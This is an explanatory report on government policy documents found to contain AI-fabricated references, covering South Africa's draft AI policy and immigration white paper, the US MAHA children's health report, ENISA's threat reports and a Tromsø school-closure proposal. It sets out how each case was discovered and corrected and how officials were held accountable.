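The delay also holds up the measures that were to follow the policy. Under the withdrawn draft's roadmap, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies planned to publish guidelines, introduce the main requirements for high-risk uses of AI and adopt strategies for individual sectors in the 2026/27 financial year. It also planned to start designing the new institutions and secure funding for them that year. The remaining measures would follow in 2027/28. This schedule was ambitious because the department expected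 to finalise the policy itself only during 2026/27, so not every target it now misses will be a result of the withdrawal.

Government staff have also had to wait for guidance on their own use of AI. Jordan-Dyani told the committee that the national policy was supposed to provide the framework for such guidance. The department has had to start work on its own internal rules without it.

The withdrawal left South Africa behind several other African countries that have adopted national AI policies. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among them. The African Union had called on its members in 2024 to adopt such policies.

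In August, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the country was missing from the bank's map of economies with a national AI strategy, and called this a direct consequence of the failed draft. That probably overstates the effect of the withdrawal. Even if all the references had been real, the comment period would have run until 10 June, and the department would then have had to revise the policy and take it back to Cabinet. South Africa would almost certainly not have had a final policy by August, so the withdrawal explains its absence from the map only if the World Bank counted drafts as strategies.

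## South Africa's Home Affairs white paper on immigration

On 30 April 2026, four days after Malatsi withdrew the draft AI policy, a second South African department said that one of its policy papers contained references that AI had apparently invented. The Department of Home Affairs, which is responsible for citizenship, immigration and refugees, withdrew the reference list but kept the policy. It argued that the policy did not depend on the list because the text did not cite it.

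### What Cabinet had approved

The Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection is a Cabinet-approved statement of government policy, of the kind that usually precedes legislation in South Africa. It proposes to merge the Citizenship Act of 1995, the Immigration Act of 2002 and the Refugees Act of 1998 into a single law. Under its "first safe country" principle, South Africa could turn away asylum seekers who had passed through another safe country or found protection there. Moyo (2026), in *Home Affairs officials suspended over AI ‘hallucinations’*, lists other reforms, including a points system for citizenship, new visa categories for remote and skilled workers, and a biometric population register.

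The department released an early version of the policy in November 2023. Cabinet approved a white paper in April 2024 but wanted a legal opinion before the department implemented it. The coalition government that took office later that year revised it. According to Acts Online's *Revised White Paper on Citizenship and Immigration Published for Comment* (2025), the department gazetted the new draft in December 2025 and invited comments until 15 February 2026.

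Cabinet approved the final white paper on 3 April, TechCentral reported. According to the announcement reproduced in UCT Libraries' *Cabinet approved the Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection* (2026), Cabinet approved it "for implementation", whereas it had approved the draft AI policy only for public comment. The false references were therefore in a settled government policy, and the next step was to draft a bill.

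### What News24 found

News24, which had published the investigation of the AI policy's references the week before, also checked the white paper's list and alerted the department. *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (Mokwena, 2026) reports that News24 could not verify or trace 102 of the 148 references, or 69%. The known share in the AI policy was 9%.

Some later reports treated this number as a count of fabrications. Bettencourt wrote in *Home affairs chops bosses for fake AI policy research* that all 102 were "completely fake". The summary in Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) suggests that News24's findings were more varied.

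| What News24 found | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Several academic titles that do not exist | Fabricated references |
| Reports attributed to international institutions that it could not trace, with links to non-existent pages | Probably fabricated in many cases, though an institution may have moved or renamed a real report |
| Entries that mix two sources, neither of them traceable | Probably fabricated |
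| Real titles with the wrong authors and publication dates | Misdescribed references |

Neither Mokwena nor Legalbrief gives a number for each kind, and it is unclear whether the 102 include the real titles with wrong details. The number of works shown not to exist is therefore between "several" and 102. It is unlikely to be close to 102, because a search for an old government or United Nations report can fail even when the report exists.

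However, those reasons cannot plausibly explain errors in most of a reference list. A missing web page doesn't explain why a reference names the wrong author or merges two reports. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town, whom Bettencourt quotes, examined the document and told News24 that AI hallucination was "very likely" and that somebody had used an AI tool to compile the list.

The 69% failure rate is surprisingly high even for a chatbot, and exceeds the 55% that Walters and Wilder found for ChatGPT in 2023. The figures are not strictly comparable, since News24 also counted references that it merely failed to trace. Still, such a high rate suggests that somebody used an old or weak model, or asked for a long bibliography on a narrow subject without letting the model search for sources.

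There is less direct evidence of AI use than in the AI policy case, where two officials acknowledged using ChatGPT. Home Affairs wrote of "apparent" hallucinations but did not name a tool or report an admission by anyone involved. Together, the pattern of faults, Shock's opinion and the department's own initial review still make AI use very probable.

### The department's defence

The department's statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, said the references seemed to have been "generated and attached to the document after the fact", because the text does not cite them. The department said the hallucinations did not "materially" affect the reforms, because these had come from public consultation and work across several departments. It apologised for an "unacceptable oversight" and withdrew the reference list until an independent investigation could establish how the false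 references got there.

The absence of citations in the text is weak evidence that the list was added later. A chatbot asked to draft a chapter with a bibliography could also have produced a text without citations followed by a list. An official who read widely but never added citations would have produced something similar. The white paper's version history would show when the list first appeared, but the department has not published it. It was also early to rule out any effect on the text, since the investigation had not yet begun to report.

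The defence is stronger on the narrower point that removing the reference list does not take away any sentence's stated support, if no sentence in the white paper cites a false source. The department also had other grounds for many of its decisions, which it described in the executive summary reproduced in the Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative's *Cabinet-Approved Final Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection* (2026). For example, critics had objected to a proposal that South Africa might withdraw from the 1951 UN Refugee Convention. The foreign ministry told Home Affairs that it did not support the idea, and a legal analysis found that withdrawal would achieve little because the country's Bill of Rights protects largely the same rights.

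The department also obtained a legal opinion on whether asylum seekers may work. The lawyers concluded that asylum seekers have no constitutional right to choose an occupation, but that the government may not ban them all from seeking jobs where work is their only way to avoid starvation and destitution. The foreign ministry and the lawyers can confirm what they advised, and the false bibliography does not affect that advice.

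Other parts of the policy are political choices. In the same summary, the department called the first safe country principle and the points system the "sovereign prerogative of the State". A government can decide to be stricter with asylum seekers without citing research, but it needs evidence to predict the results, such as how many people the rules will affect and whether neighbouring countries will take those people back.

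The University of the Witwatersrand had criticised the policy's use of evidence before anyone publicly questioned the references. In its comments on the draft, it wrote that the paper was "moving towards evidence-based policy making" but was "not yet there". It asked the department to release the four reports the paper drew on and more of the data behind the proposals. One table, for instance, gave the number of asylum applications granted but not the grounds for granting them, which the university considered critical information.

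The department seems to have had at least four real sources that it had not made public, while it published a list of 148, most of which readers could not trace. Withdrawing the list removed the false references but did not supply the missing evidence. The department could have replaced it with a short list of the reports, data and legal opinions that the drafters had used, but its statement did not promise one.

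### What the list was for

If the policy did not draw on the reference list, the list was probably included out of convention, since policy papers usually end with a bibliography and a long one makes a paper look well researched. Readers would have assumed that the drafters had consulted the 148 works listed. If the department's account is right, they had not, and the list would have been misleading even if every work on it had been real.

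The list may instead have been a record, however garbled, of what the drafters had read. It would then have had an honest purpose, but the department's defence would be weaker, because the false entries might reflect false information that had reached the text. The department cannot defend the policy by calling the list irrelevant while also maintaining that the list was a fair account of the research behind it.

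Shock also doubted the 46 references that News24 did not fault. According to Bettencourt, he thought that with so many fakes in the list, the white paper had probably used the real sources incorrectly too. If the text cites none of the 148 references, this criticism doesn't quite fit, because no source is connected to a claim. But he had good reason to doubt that anybody had read the 46, since a chatbot can correctly list a famous report for someone who has never opened it.

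TechCentral asked how two Cabinet-approved documents in quick succession had cleared internal scrutiny with invented references. A reviewer could have seen that something was wrong with the white paper without looking up any of the works it listed. Comparing the reference list with the text would have shown that the paper cited none of its 148 references, and clicking on a few links would have led to missing pages.

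It is unclear which reviewers could have caught the fabricated references, because the department did not say whether "after the fact" meant before or after Cabinet's decision. Either ministers approved a paper with an unchecked reference list, or an official was later able to add 148 references to the finished policy without anyone checking them, which is arguably worse. Acts Online describes the list as part of the draft published for comment in December 2025. That may be loose wording in an updated article, but if it is correct, the public also missed the problem for about nine weeks.

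The department had 39 days between the close of comments on 15 February and the final version, dated 26 March, to finish analysing what it called "thousands of inputs" from the public, revise the paper and prepare it for Cabinet. The schedule was tight but not impossible, since officials could have started on the comments before the deadline. Time pressure is a plausible reason for somebody to have left the bibliography to a chatbot, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

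### Why one policy survived and the other did not

Malatsi had rejected a very similar defence from his own officials when he withdrew the AI policy. Home Affairs kept its policy even though its reference list was much worse.

There were reasons to treat the two documents differently. The immigration policy had been through two rounds of public consultation and a legal review, while the AI draft had been open for comment for 16 days. Reversing a policy Cabinet had approved for implementation would have been a bigger step than withdrawing a draft. But a final policy needs sound evidence more than a draft does, and Home Affairs, like the communications department, did not yet know how AI had been involved. It could have paused work on the bill until the investigation established whether a chatbot had written any of the text.

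The department did not announce a pause. On 15 May, the Home Affairs minister, Leon Schreiber, told MPs in a budget debate that the department would now turn the white paper into a draft bill. According to the South African Parliament's *Unrevised Hansard* (2026), he did not mention the references in his opening speech. Mosa Chabane, the ANC MP who chairs the Home Affairs committee, did not mention them either and urged Cabinet to speed up the bill. The speakers for two opposition parties, uMkhonto weSizwe and the Economic Freedom Fighters, attacked the department over idle self-service kiosks and overcrowded offices. Schreiber's reception was much gentler than the one Malatsi got from his own committee, although both belong to the DA.

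The bill gives Parliament another chance to examine the policy. MPs can ask for the evidence behind each clause, including the four reports that the University of the Witwatersrand wanted to see. They will have less information to work with if the white paper still has no reference list by then.

### The suspensions and the review

The department placed a chief director on precautionary suspension on the afternoon of 30 April. The Citizen's *Two Home Affairs officials suspended after AI ‘hallucinations’ found in policy paper* identifies this official as the head of the citizenship and immigration unit. A director who had helped draft the paper was due to be suspended on Monday 4 May. The department did not name either official.

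Suspending a chief director, who ranks two levels below the head of a department, extended the inquiry beyond the people who had typed the document, but not to the more senior officials who had let it go forward.

Home Affairs also appointed two independent law firms, one to manage the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, a period of 41 months. ChatGPT was released on that date, which the department described as the public release of the first large language model. Earlier language models were already public, but few officials are likely to have used them for drafting.

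This review went further than anything the communications department announced. It was a sensible response, because News24 had found the problem by checking one document and nobody knew how many others had it. The review period also covers every version of the white paper since November 2023, so the reviewers could establish when the list first appeared and whether Home Affairs' account is correct. In its statement, however, Home Affairs did not name the firms, set a deadline or commit to publishing the results.

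Home Affairs promised to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process. In a separate statement as coordinator of the DA's ministers, Schreiber said that all their departments would have to verify AI use and that he would ask Cabinet to apply the same approach across government, according to MyBroadband's *Home Affairs suspends senior officials over policy which used fake AI research* (2026).

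No result from either law firm appears to have been published as of early December 2026, seven months later. In late November, *Incident 1548*, the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, listed no review findings or disciplinary outcome. On 30 November the department announced that it had dismissed four officials for serious misconduct, as part of a wider campaign that had led to 102 dismissals. The announcement, in SAnews' *Home Affairs dismisses four officials for serious misconduct* (2026), does not mention AI or the white paper, and there is no public evidence that either suspended official was among the four.

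## The US "Make America Healthy Again" report

Nearly a year before South Africa withdrew its AI policy, the US government published a report on children's health that cited at least seven works that do not appear to exist. The report cited them in footnotes, whereas the South African policy did not cite its false references in the text. Readers of the US report could therefore see which sentence each missing study was supposed to support, and what happened to that sentence after the citation was removed.

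### What the commission promised

President Donald Trump created the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission by executive order on 13 February 2025. Its chair was the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the Make America Healthy Again Commission* (2025). The other members included several Cabinet secretaries and the heads of the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration. The commission had 100 days to assess what was known about chronic disease in children and 180 days to produce a strategy. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the assessment on 22 May, two days before the deadline, in *MAHA Commission Unveils Landmark Report Exposing Root Causes of Childhood Chronic Disease* (2025).

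The MAHA Commission's *The MAHA Report* (2025) described today's children as the sickest generation in American history in terms of chronic disease. It blamed ultra-processed food, chemicals in the environment, a lack of exercise combined with chronic stress, and too much medicine. It also called for more research into possible links between vaccines and chronic disease.

The order that created the commission directed it to prioritise "gold-standard research", according to a summary by the American Hospital Association (2025), and Kennedy said the report met that standard. The commission had also raised the standard for its own work by writing that drug companies had distorted much of the medical literature and that peer review was "ineffective and biased". It was asking parents and doctors to trust its reading of the research over that of medical societies, so its case depended heavily on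 its citations. Trump signed an order on "gold standard" science on 23 May, less than a week before the false citations came to light.

### How NOTUS found the missing studies

On 29 May, a week after the report came out, NOTUS, a news site run by the nonprofit Allbritton Journalism Institute, published *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, by Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto. The reporters had contacted researchers named in the footnotes, checked the journals' tables of contents, followed links and searched for exact titles. They concluded that seven of the cited works did not seem to exist. Dozens of other citations had broken links, wrong issue numbers, or missing or incorrect authors.

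The report has 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*, so the seven make up 1.3% of them, far below the 9% of references known to be fictitious in South Africa's AI policy. But NOTUS did not say how many of the 522 it had checked, so seven is a minimum.

The fact-checking site PolitiFact gave a different count. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, wrote that four of the seven citations were to papers that don't exist and the other three misrepresented real papers. NOTUS named only four of the missing works in its article, which may explain the difference. The administration soon replaced all seven citations.

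The false references may have been concentrated in certain chapters. The four that NOTUS named are footnotes 370, 420, 521 and 522, all in the chapters on children's behaviour and on medicine. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, annotated the MAHA Commission's report, mainly the introduction and the parts on chemicals and corporate influence, and found the references they spot-checked there "generally correct". Different people, with different citation habits, may have drafted different chapters.

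### What the missing studies supported

Footnote 370 lists the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as the first author of a 2022 article in *JAMA Pediatrics* about adolescents' mental health and substance use during the pandemic. The commission cited it for the claim that about 20–25% of adolescents reported symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% symptoms of depression, with much higher rates among girls. Keyes told NOTUS that she had studied the topic but had not published a paper in that journal with that title or those co-authors. The journal issue contains no such article, and the DOI link does not work. Tuquero also searched for the article and did not find it.

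This reference fits the pattern that Topaz described in biomedical papers. The claim itself was roughly right, as the later correction showed.

The two missing studies on drug advertising mattered more. The MAHA Commission argued that television advertisements lead to inappropriate prescriptions. It cited four studies of drugs used by adults, then presented "two specific studies on children" as "broadly illustrative of the problem". One, attributed to "Shah, M. B., et al." in *Pediatrics* (2008), had supposedly found that advertisements for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) drugs used vague lists of symptoms that included normal childhood behaviour, and that parents who saw them overestimated how common ADHD was and asked for drugs their children did not need. The other, attributed to "Findling, R. L., et al." (2009), had supposedly found much the same for antidepressants and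 teenagers.

Neither article is in the table of contents of the journal cited for it. Robert Findling is a real psychiatric researcher, but a spokesperson for his university confirmed to NOTUS that he had not written the paper. NOTUS could not find an ADHD researcher who matched "Shah". The report is about children's health, but the passage had no evidence about children without these two studies.

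The commission also described what these non-existent studies had found, including that parents overestimate ADHD. A drafter may have written the claims first and asked a chatbot for sources, or copied both from another document. Or the chatbot may have invented the findings along with the studies, in which case AI supplied part of the report's content as well as its references.

The fourth missing work that NOTUS named was about asthma. The commission wrote that "an estimated 25-40% of mild cases are overprescribed" and cited a 2017 article in *Pediatrics* by Harold Farber, a specialist in children's lung disease. Farber denied writing it or ever working with the other listed authors. He had done similar research, but it used 2011 to 2015 data from a single Texas health plan for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income Americans. He told NOTUS that applying those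 results to the whole country in 2025 would take "a tremendous leap of faith".

### The "oaicite" marker

The Washington Post soon found a more direct sign of AI use. Some web addresses in the footnotes contained "oaicite", which ChatGPT users had previously reported seeing in the chatbot's answers. "OAI" is a common abbreviation for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The term seems to be a placeholder that the chatbot's interface normally turns into a clickable source. It stays in the text if the conversion fails or if somebody copies the text before the conversion happens.

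One of these markers is in the second footnote of an early copy of the MAHA Commission's report, which still has a draft stamp on two pages. The footnote cites a report by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, and the web address is followed directly by code containing "oaicite" and the number 3. Whoever added the citation almost certainly got it from ChatGPT, or copied it from someone who had.

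The Independent reported that experts saw the markers as definitive signs that OpenAI's technology had generated the references. eWeek's *Alleged AI Controversy* more cautiously described them as a sign that the drafters may have used AI. The cautious reading is better because the markers do not show who used ChatGPT or for what. The Commonwealth Fund report is real, and none of the four missing studies that NOTUS named has a marker in the early copy.

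If ChatGPT adds the marker when it cites a page it has just looked up, marked references should usually be real. The missing studies could have come from answers that the chatbot wrote without searching, which would leave no marker. Two other footnotes in the early copy, 366 and 413, contain stray brackets that look like Markdown, a simple formatting language. Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, but many people and other programs use it too, so the brackets are much weaker evidence of chatbot use than the marker.

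The main evidence that AI invented the missing studies is therefore the references themselves. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told Tuquero that citing several non-existent articles was "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Together with the evidence that somebody on the project had used ChatGPT, this makes it very likely that AI invented the studies.

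When reporters asked whether AI had been used in the report, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, answered "I can't speak to that" and referred the question to HHS, according to Dolby in *The White House Blames ‘Formatting Issues’ for the MAHA Report’s Citation Problems*. The statement HHS then gave NOTUS did not mention AI. KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* (2025) noted on 30 May that the White House had still not confirmed that AI was used.

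### Real studies, wrong findings

Several scientists told NOTUS that the commission had cited their real work for claims it did not support. The commission had used one review as evidence that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Joanne McKenzie, a biostatistician who worked on the review, said it had not covered therapy. It had compared antidepressants only with each other and with placebo.

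The report cited Mariana Figueiro's study in a passage about how evening screen use affects children's sleep. She said that the participants were college students, that the commission had named the wrong journal, and that the commission's conclusions were "not accurate". She had done more relevant research and would have suggested it if asked.

The commission also wrote that antipsychotic prescriptions for children had risen by 800% between 1993 and 2009. NOTUS found that the cited paper reported an eightfold rise between 1995 and 2005. An eightfold rise is an increase of 700%, not 800%.

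Both AI models and people in a hurry make errors like these. Some of the other faults in the early copy look human. Footnotes 337 and 338 give the same title and journal but different authors, and footnotes 340 and 343 credit the same magazine article to two different people. Footnote 425 is supposed to explain how the commission compared ADHD prescriptions in the US, Britain and Japan, but it refers to "references 391, 399, and 400", which are a web page about government pressure on social media companies and two papers on the benefits of nature. Somebody probably added or removed footnotes without updating the numbers. Anyone who read the footnotes in order could have noticed all three problems without looking up any sources.

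### "Formatting issues"

The White House began correcting the report before NOTUS published its article. NOTUS found that a version posted earlier that week, with a file name ending in "CLEAN", had notes inside five citations saying that staff had fixed links or author names on Tuesday 27 May.

On Thursday 29 May, after the article appeared, Leavitt told reporters that there were "some formatting issues" and that the administration would update the report. Copies in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, show that a corrected file replaced the old one between 10:15 a.m. and 3:28 p.m. that day. According to Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, officials had replaced two of the seven missing works with real studies by the same authors and the other five with entirely different references. NOTUS eventually counted at least 18 citations that officials had edited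 or swapped.

| Original claim | Original source | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents report anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | Missing study attributed to Keyes | A 2024 report by the health policy organisation KFF, with figures of 21% and 17% |
| Advertisements for ADHD drugs and antidepressants use vague symptom lists and lead parents to make inappropriate requests | Missing studies attributed to Shah and Findling | Advertising "is believed to encourage greater use" of psychiatric drugs in adolescents, citing a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
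| 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | Missing study attributed to Farber | "Evidence of overprescription" in mild cases with no percentage, citing Farber's real study in Texas |
| Therapy works better than medication for children's mental health | Real review that did not cover therapy | Real overview that covered only adults |
| Recess and physical education have declined since the 1970s | Real title with the wrong authors | Real study of how recess affects classroom behaviour |

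Tuquero wrote that the new sources backed the report's findings, but several did not. The psychologist Pim Cuijpers, whose overview replaced the review that McKenzie worked on, told NOTUS that his research was on adults and was "not usable in adolescents". It also found that therapy and antidepressants together worked better than either alone, which the commission left out. Farber still objected to the new sentence on asthma, because doctors both overprescribe and underprescribe asthma drugs. The study that replaced footnote 337 compared eight- and nine-year-olds with and without daily recess, so it could not show a decline since the 1970s.

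In these cases, officials seem to have kept the claim and looked for a new source to support it. They had at most about five hours for the first batch, enough to find seven real articles but hardly enough to read them and reconsider the claims. They ended up replacing fabricated references with misdescribed ones, which are harder to catch.

The White House also stopped marking its changes that Thursday and deleted the notes about earlier ones. David Michaels, an epidemiologist, told NOTUS that it is "a basic practice of scientific journals to note when corrections are made". Staff kept editing through the night and removed traces of the chatbot, including one of the "oaicite" markers, according to Post reporting summarised by The Daily Beast. An Undark reader looked in the report for the two advertising studies and could not find them. Undark's editors explained that officials had removed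 them, and pointed to an archived copy of the original.

HHS spokesperson Emily Hilliard told NOTUS that the department had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors" but that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". She was right if "the substance" means the broad argument that food, chemicals, inactivity and medicine are making American children unhealthy. Seven of the 522 references were too few to support that argument on their own, and the correction did not change it.

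The defence fails for some of the claims. The figures on anxiety and depression stayed almost the same, but the asthma percentages disappeared, and a specific finding about parents and ADHD became a general statement of belief. "Formatting issues" was also a poor description, because a formatting error cannot produce a citation to a study that does not exist. Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical contributor to CBS News, called the errors "not just sloppiness but really unethical behavior".

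### Who answered for it

Leavitt said the White House had "complete confidence" in Kennedy. Neither she nor Hilliard said who had compiled the footnotes. In South Africa, both departments suspended officials within days but did not name them.

Democratic Senator Patty Murray told NOTUS that "using fake citations fully discredits this report". That goes too far, since many of the footnotes cite real research. On 2 June Stephen Lynch, whom Common Dreams described as the top Democrat on the House oversight committee, wrote to Kennedy asking for every draft of the report and all communications about its citations by 16 June. Lynch (2025) requested them so that Congress could judge how far the commission had relied on AI.

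The day after that deadline, the House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) sent their own letter requesting "a prompt and honest explanation" of the errors. They also wanted a list of the AI tools the commission had used, according to *Lawmakers demand answers over alleged fabrications in MAHA health report* (Schuit, 2025).

The drafts Lynch requested would show when each missing study was first cited and whether the claim was there before the reference. But House Democrats were in the minority and could not force HHS to hand anything over. Their letters did not open a formal inquiry, and it is unclear whether HHS answered them or disciplined anyone.

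### The strategy

The commission published its strategy on 9 September 2025, four weeks after the 180-day deadline, and HHS announced it in *MAHA Commission Unveils Sweeping Strategy to Make Our Children Healthy Again* (2025). Scientific American's *A ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Goes Easy on the Food Industry* attributed the delay to revisions by the White House and noted that most of the criticism of the food industry was gone. Proposals to deregulate small farms and a long list of questions for further research had replaced it.

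The May report made claims about what was harming children, and readers could check each one against the study in the footnote. The strategy depended less on its sources, because a plan to investigate a question does not need a study that has already answered it. It therefore gave fact-checkers less to check, but it also did little to repair the evidence for the first report's claims.

Kennedy has since repeated the report's central claim in stronger terms. In September 2026 he told a Republican convention that the US had "the sickest children in the history of the world". Tuquero rated the statement false.

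## Cases at the EU's cybersecurity agency, in Tromsø and in Alaska

Between October 2024 and January 2026, readers found false references in documents from three smaller public bodies: the European Union's cybersecurity agency, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø and Alaska's education department. All three admitted using AI. Tromsø also commissioned an outside inquiry and had to release hundreds of pages of chat logs, so the evidence of how the errors arose is much better for Tromsø than for South Africa or the United States.

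### ENISA's threat reports

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) advises EU countries on defending their networks. Its main publication is an annual survey of cyberattacks. ENISA published the 2025 edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), in October. It draws on 4,875 incidents from the year to June 2025, which analysts collected mainly from public sources.

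The footnotes in this report are there "to validate findings and statements", according to ENISA's *Cyber Threats* web page. Boutemeur and colleagues write that they link an attack to a particular state only if national authorities or trusted security companies have already done so, and that they cite these sources. A reader who doubts that Russia was behind an attack therefore has to look up the source cited in the footnote.

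Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, security researchers at Westfälische Hochschule in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, checked the footnotes. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, they grew suspicious because many passages seemed inconclusive to them, and many of the links they clicked did not work. They found that 26 of the 492 footnotes, just over 5%, were wrong. They also found signs of AI use in a second ENISA report, from November 2025, but the press coverage gives no count for that one.

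The researchers found better evidence in the wording of the web addresses than in the dead links, which prove little by themselves. One footnote linked to a supposed Microsoft page about a Russian hacker group, and the address contained the name "APT29". Many security companies use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. hatr, a journalist who interviewed one of the researchers, noted that Microsoft is strict about such names and has published a guide to them. A language model could easily make this mistake, because "APT29" would have appeared near many discussions of the group in its training data, and web addresses often repeat words from the page's title.

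### What ENISA admitted

ENISA acknowledged the errors when the German magazine Der Spiegel asked about them. It took responsibility for "deficiencies", blamed "human errors" and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". According to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, ENISA also said that the AI had accidentally altered the links and the core content was still valid.

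This explanation is plausible because a chatbot asked to improve the English in a passage writes the whole passage out again, including any web addresses, instead of correcting individual words as a spellchecker does. One wrong character is enough to break a link.

If ENISA is right, many of the 26 footnotes misdescribed real sources by giving the wrong address. The published evidence does not establish the stronger claim in Der Spiegel's summary, reproduced in Ground News' *Cyberagentur Enisa* (2026), that many of the sources do not exist. A dead link shows that there is no page at that address, but the page may exist at a slightly different one. A few of the links may also have broken for ordinary reasons.

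The distinction doesn't much help someone trying to check the report, because its footnotes are largely web addresses with no author, title or date. If the address is wrong, the reader has almost nothing to search for. South Africa's six fictitious references, by contrast, gave full details but no links.

ENISA's explanation also doesn't account for the inconclusive passages that first made the researchers suspicious, because altered links would not make an argument inconclusive. People write such passages too, so they are weak evidence that AI drafted any of the text, but "minor editorial revisions" may understate ENISA's use of AI. Comparing the report before and after the AI edit would show what AI changed, but ENISA does not appear to have published the earlier drafts.

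The order of the work may explain why nobody caught the errors. Boutemeur and colleagues thank several outside groups for their feedback and "validation", including networks of national officials and of the teams that respond to cyberattacks. If staff ran the text through an AI tool after these groups had read it, the reviewers would have seen working links, and only the last person to handle the document could have caught the problem. Dietrich said that "all it would have taken was one click" to do so.

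### What the corrected version discloses

ENISA kept the report online and corrected it. The log on the last page of the current version has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, each consisting of the words "References edited".

The earliest press report that Ground News lists is from 8 January 2026, so the first edit came before the public heard about the problem. ENISA therefore knew of some faults by December at the latest. The second edit suggests that the first did not fix everything.

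The log does not show which footnotes changed or why. ENISA has admitted using AI on the report but does not disclose this in the opening pages or the methodology chapter. Someone who downloads the report today could reasonably assume the edits were routine maintenance. ENISA still did better than the White House, where staff deleted the notes about their corrections to the MAHA report.

The corrected version still ends at footnote 492, so ENISA seems to have repaired or replaced the faulty references instead of deleting them. That fits its claim that there were real sources behind the broken links, but the count would be the same if staff had looked for new sources to support the old sentences, as US officials did. Comparing the footnotes in the two versions would show whether the sources changed.

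ENISA was probably right that the errors did not affect its main findings. For example, its estimate that about 60% of intrusions began with phishing comes from its own collection of incidents and does not depend on any single footnote. Claims about particular attacks are more likely to be affected, but the press reports do not list which of them the 26 footnotes supported.

No decision depended on the report, so most of the damage was to ENISA's reputation. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, called the affair "embarrassing" for a body that is supposed to be Europe's central source of independent expertise. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law quoted by Rest of World, blamed the lack of a mandatory check and of a clear rule on AI use. ENISA (2026) has since adopted a policy that requires human checks of footnotes and acknowledgement of AI use.

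### Tromsø's school proposal

In Tromsø, in northern Norway, the false references were in a proposal to close schools. The municipality was trying to cut several hundred million kroner from its budget. Its *Strukturdokument* (2025) counted 35 schools and 84 kindergartens, and reported that 46% of available capacity was in use in rural districts and 71% in urban areas. It argued for fewer, larger units, based on research, the experience of other municipalities and extensive local analysis. The research was in a separate background document. The municipality sent both documents out for consultation on 18 February 2025, with eight schools marked for closure.

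Staff in teacher education at the University of Tromsø checked the references while writing their response to the consultation. They could not find several of the works and alerted the media. The local newspaper iTromsø published the story on 27 March. *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026) describes how the newspaper's journalists searched the web, university archives, library records and Norway's national register of research publications. They also phoned researchers named in the report, who told them that the references and quotations did not exist.

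The municipality admitted using AI and hired the consulting firm PwC to investigate. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) confirmed seven invented sources, all in the chapter on research.

| Listed author and year | Title, in translation | Listed publisher or institution |
|---|---|---|
| Bakke and Svensen (2018) | Recruitment and Stability in the Education Sector: Experiences from Norwegian Municipalities | Gyldendal |
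| Berg and Thorsen (2020) | Educational Structures and Geographical Adaptation in Rural Districts | NTNU |
| Haug (2014) | Inclusion and Quality in Kindergarten and School | Universitetsforlaget |
| Jørgensen and Hansen (2019) | Efficient Combined Schools and Kindergartens: An Analysis of Centralisation and Use of Resources | University of Stavanger |
| Nordahl and others (2018) | Quality in School: Learning, Well-being and Relationships | Cappelen Damm |
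| Wiborg and Larsen (2016) | Flexible Learning Environments and Changing Pupil Numbers: An Assessment of Adaptable Buildings | Kommuneforlaget |
| NOVA (2019) | Kindergartens in Norway: Advantages and Disadvantages of Different Sizes | NOVA, a social research institute |

Giske and colleagues mention 18 references in the report. If that was the whole list, at least 39% of it was false. They also ran the report through ZeroGPT, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and it flagged nine of the 18 references as AI-written. This is much weaker evidence than the seven false references PwC found, because ZeroGPT analyzes only the wording and cannot check whether a book exists.

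### How ChatGPT came to invent the research

PwC found that someone had asked ChatGPT to summarise the working group's text about school sizes and then asked it for sources. ChatGPT added citations to the text, some of them invented.

The claims were therefore written before the sources were added. A researcher who works in that order has to find a real study or drop the claim, but ChatGPT could add references without doing either. This is the clearest confirmation in any of the government cases that asking a chatbot to add references to an existing text can produce fake ones.

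Several safeguards failed afterwards. Somebody left a comment in the working document asking whether AI had generated the sources, but no single person was responsible for following it up. According to an iTromsø headline, this warning came two months before publication. The working group told PwC that it had started but not finished checking the reference list, and that managers had brought its deadline forward by two days. Senior staff received the documents on a Friday, and the group presented them to the heads of schools and kindergartens the following Monday.

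From September 2024, the municipality's AI policy required employees never to assume that AI text was correct and to label any that nobody had reviewed. But the municipality had given them no training, and some members of the group used private ChatGPT accounts for their work. PwC could not tell whether the policy was in force when the members asked for the sources. The group's list of 21 risks to the project, which ranged from local opposition to a shortage of time, did not include AI.

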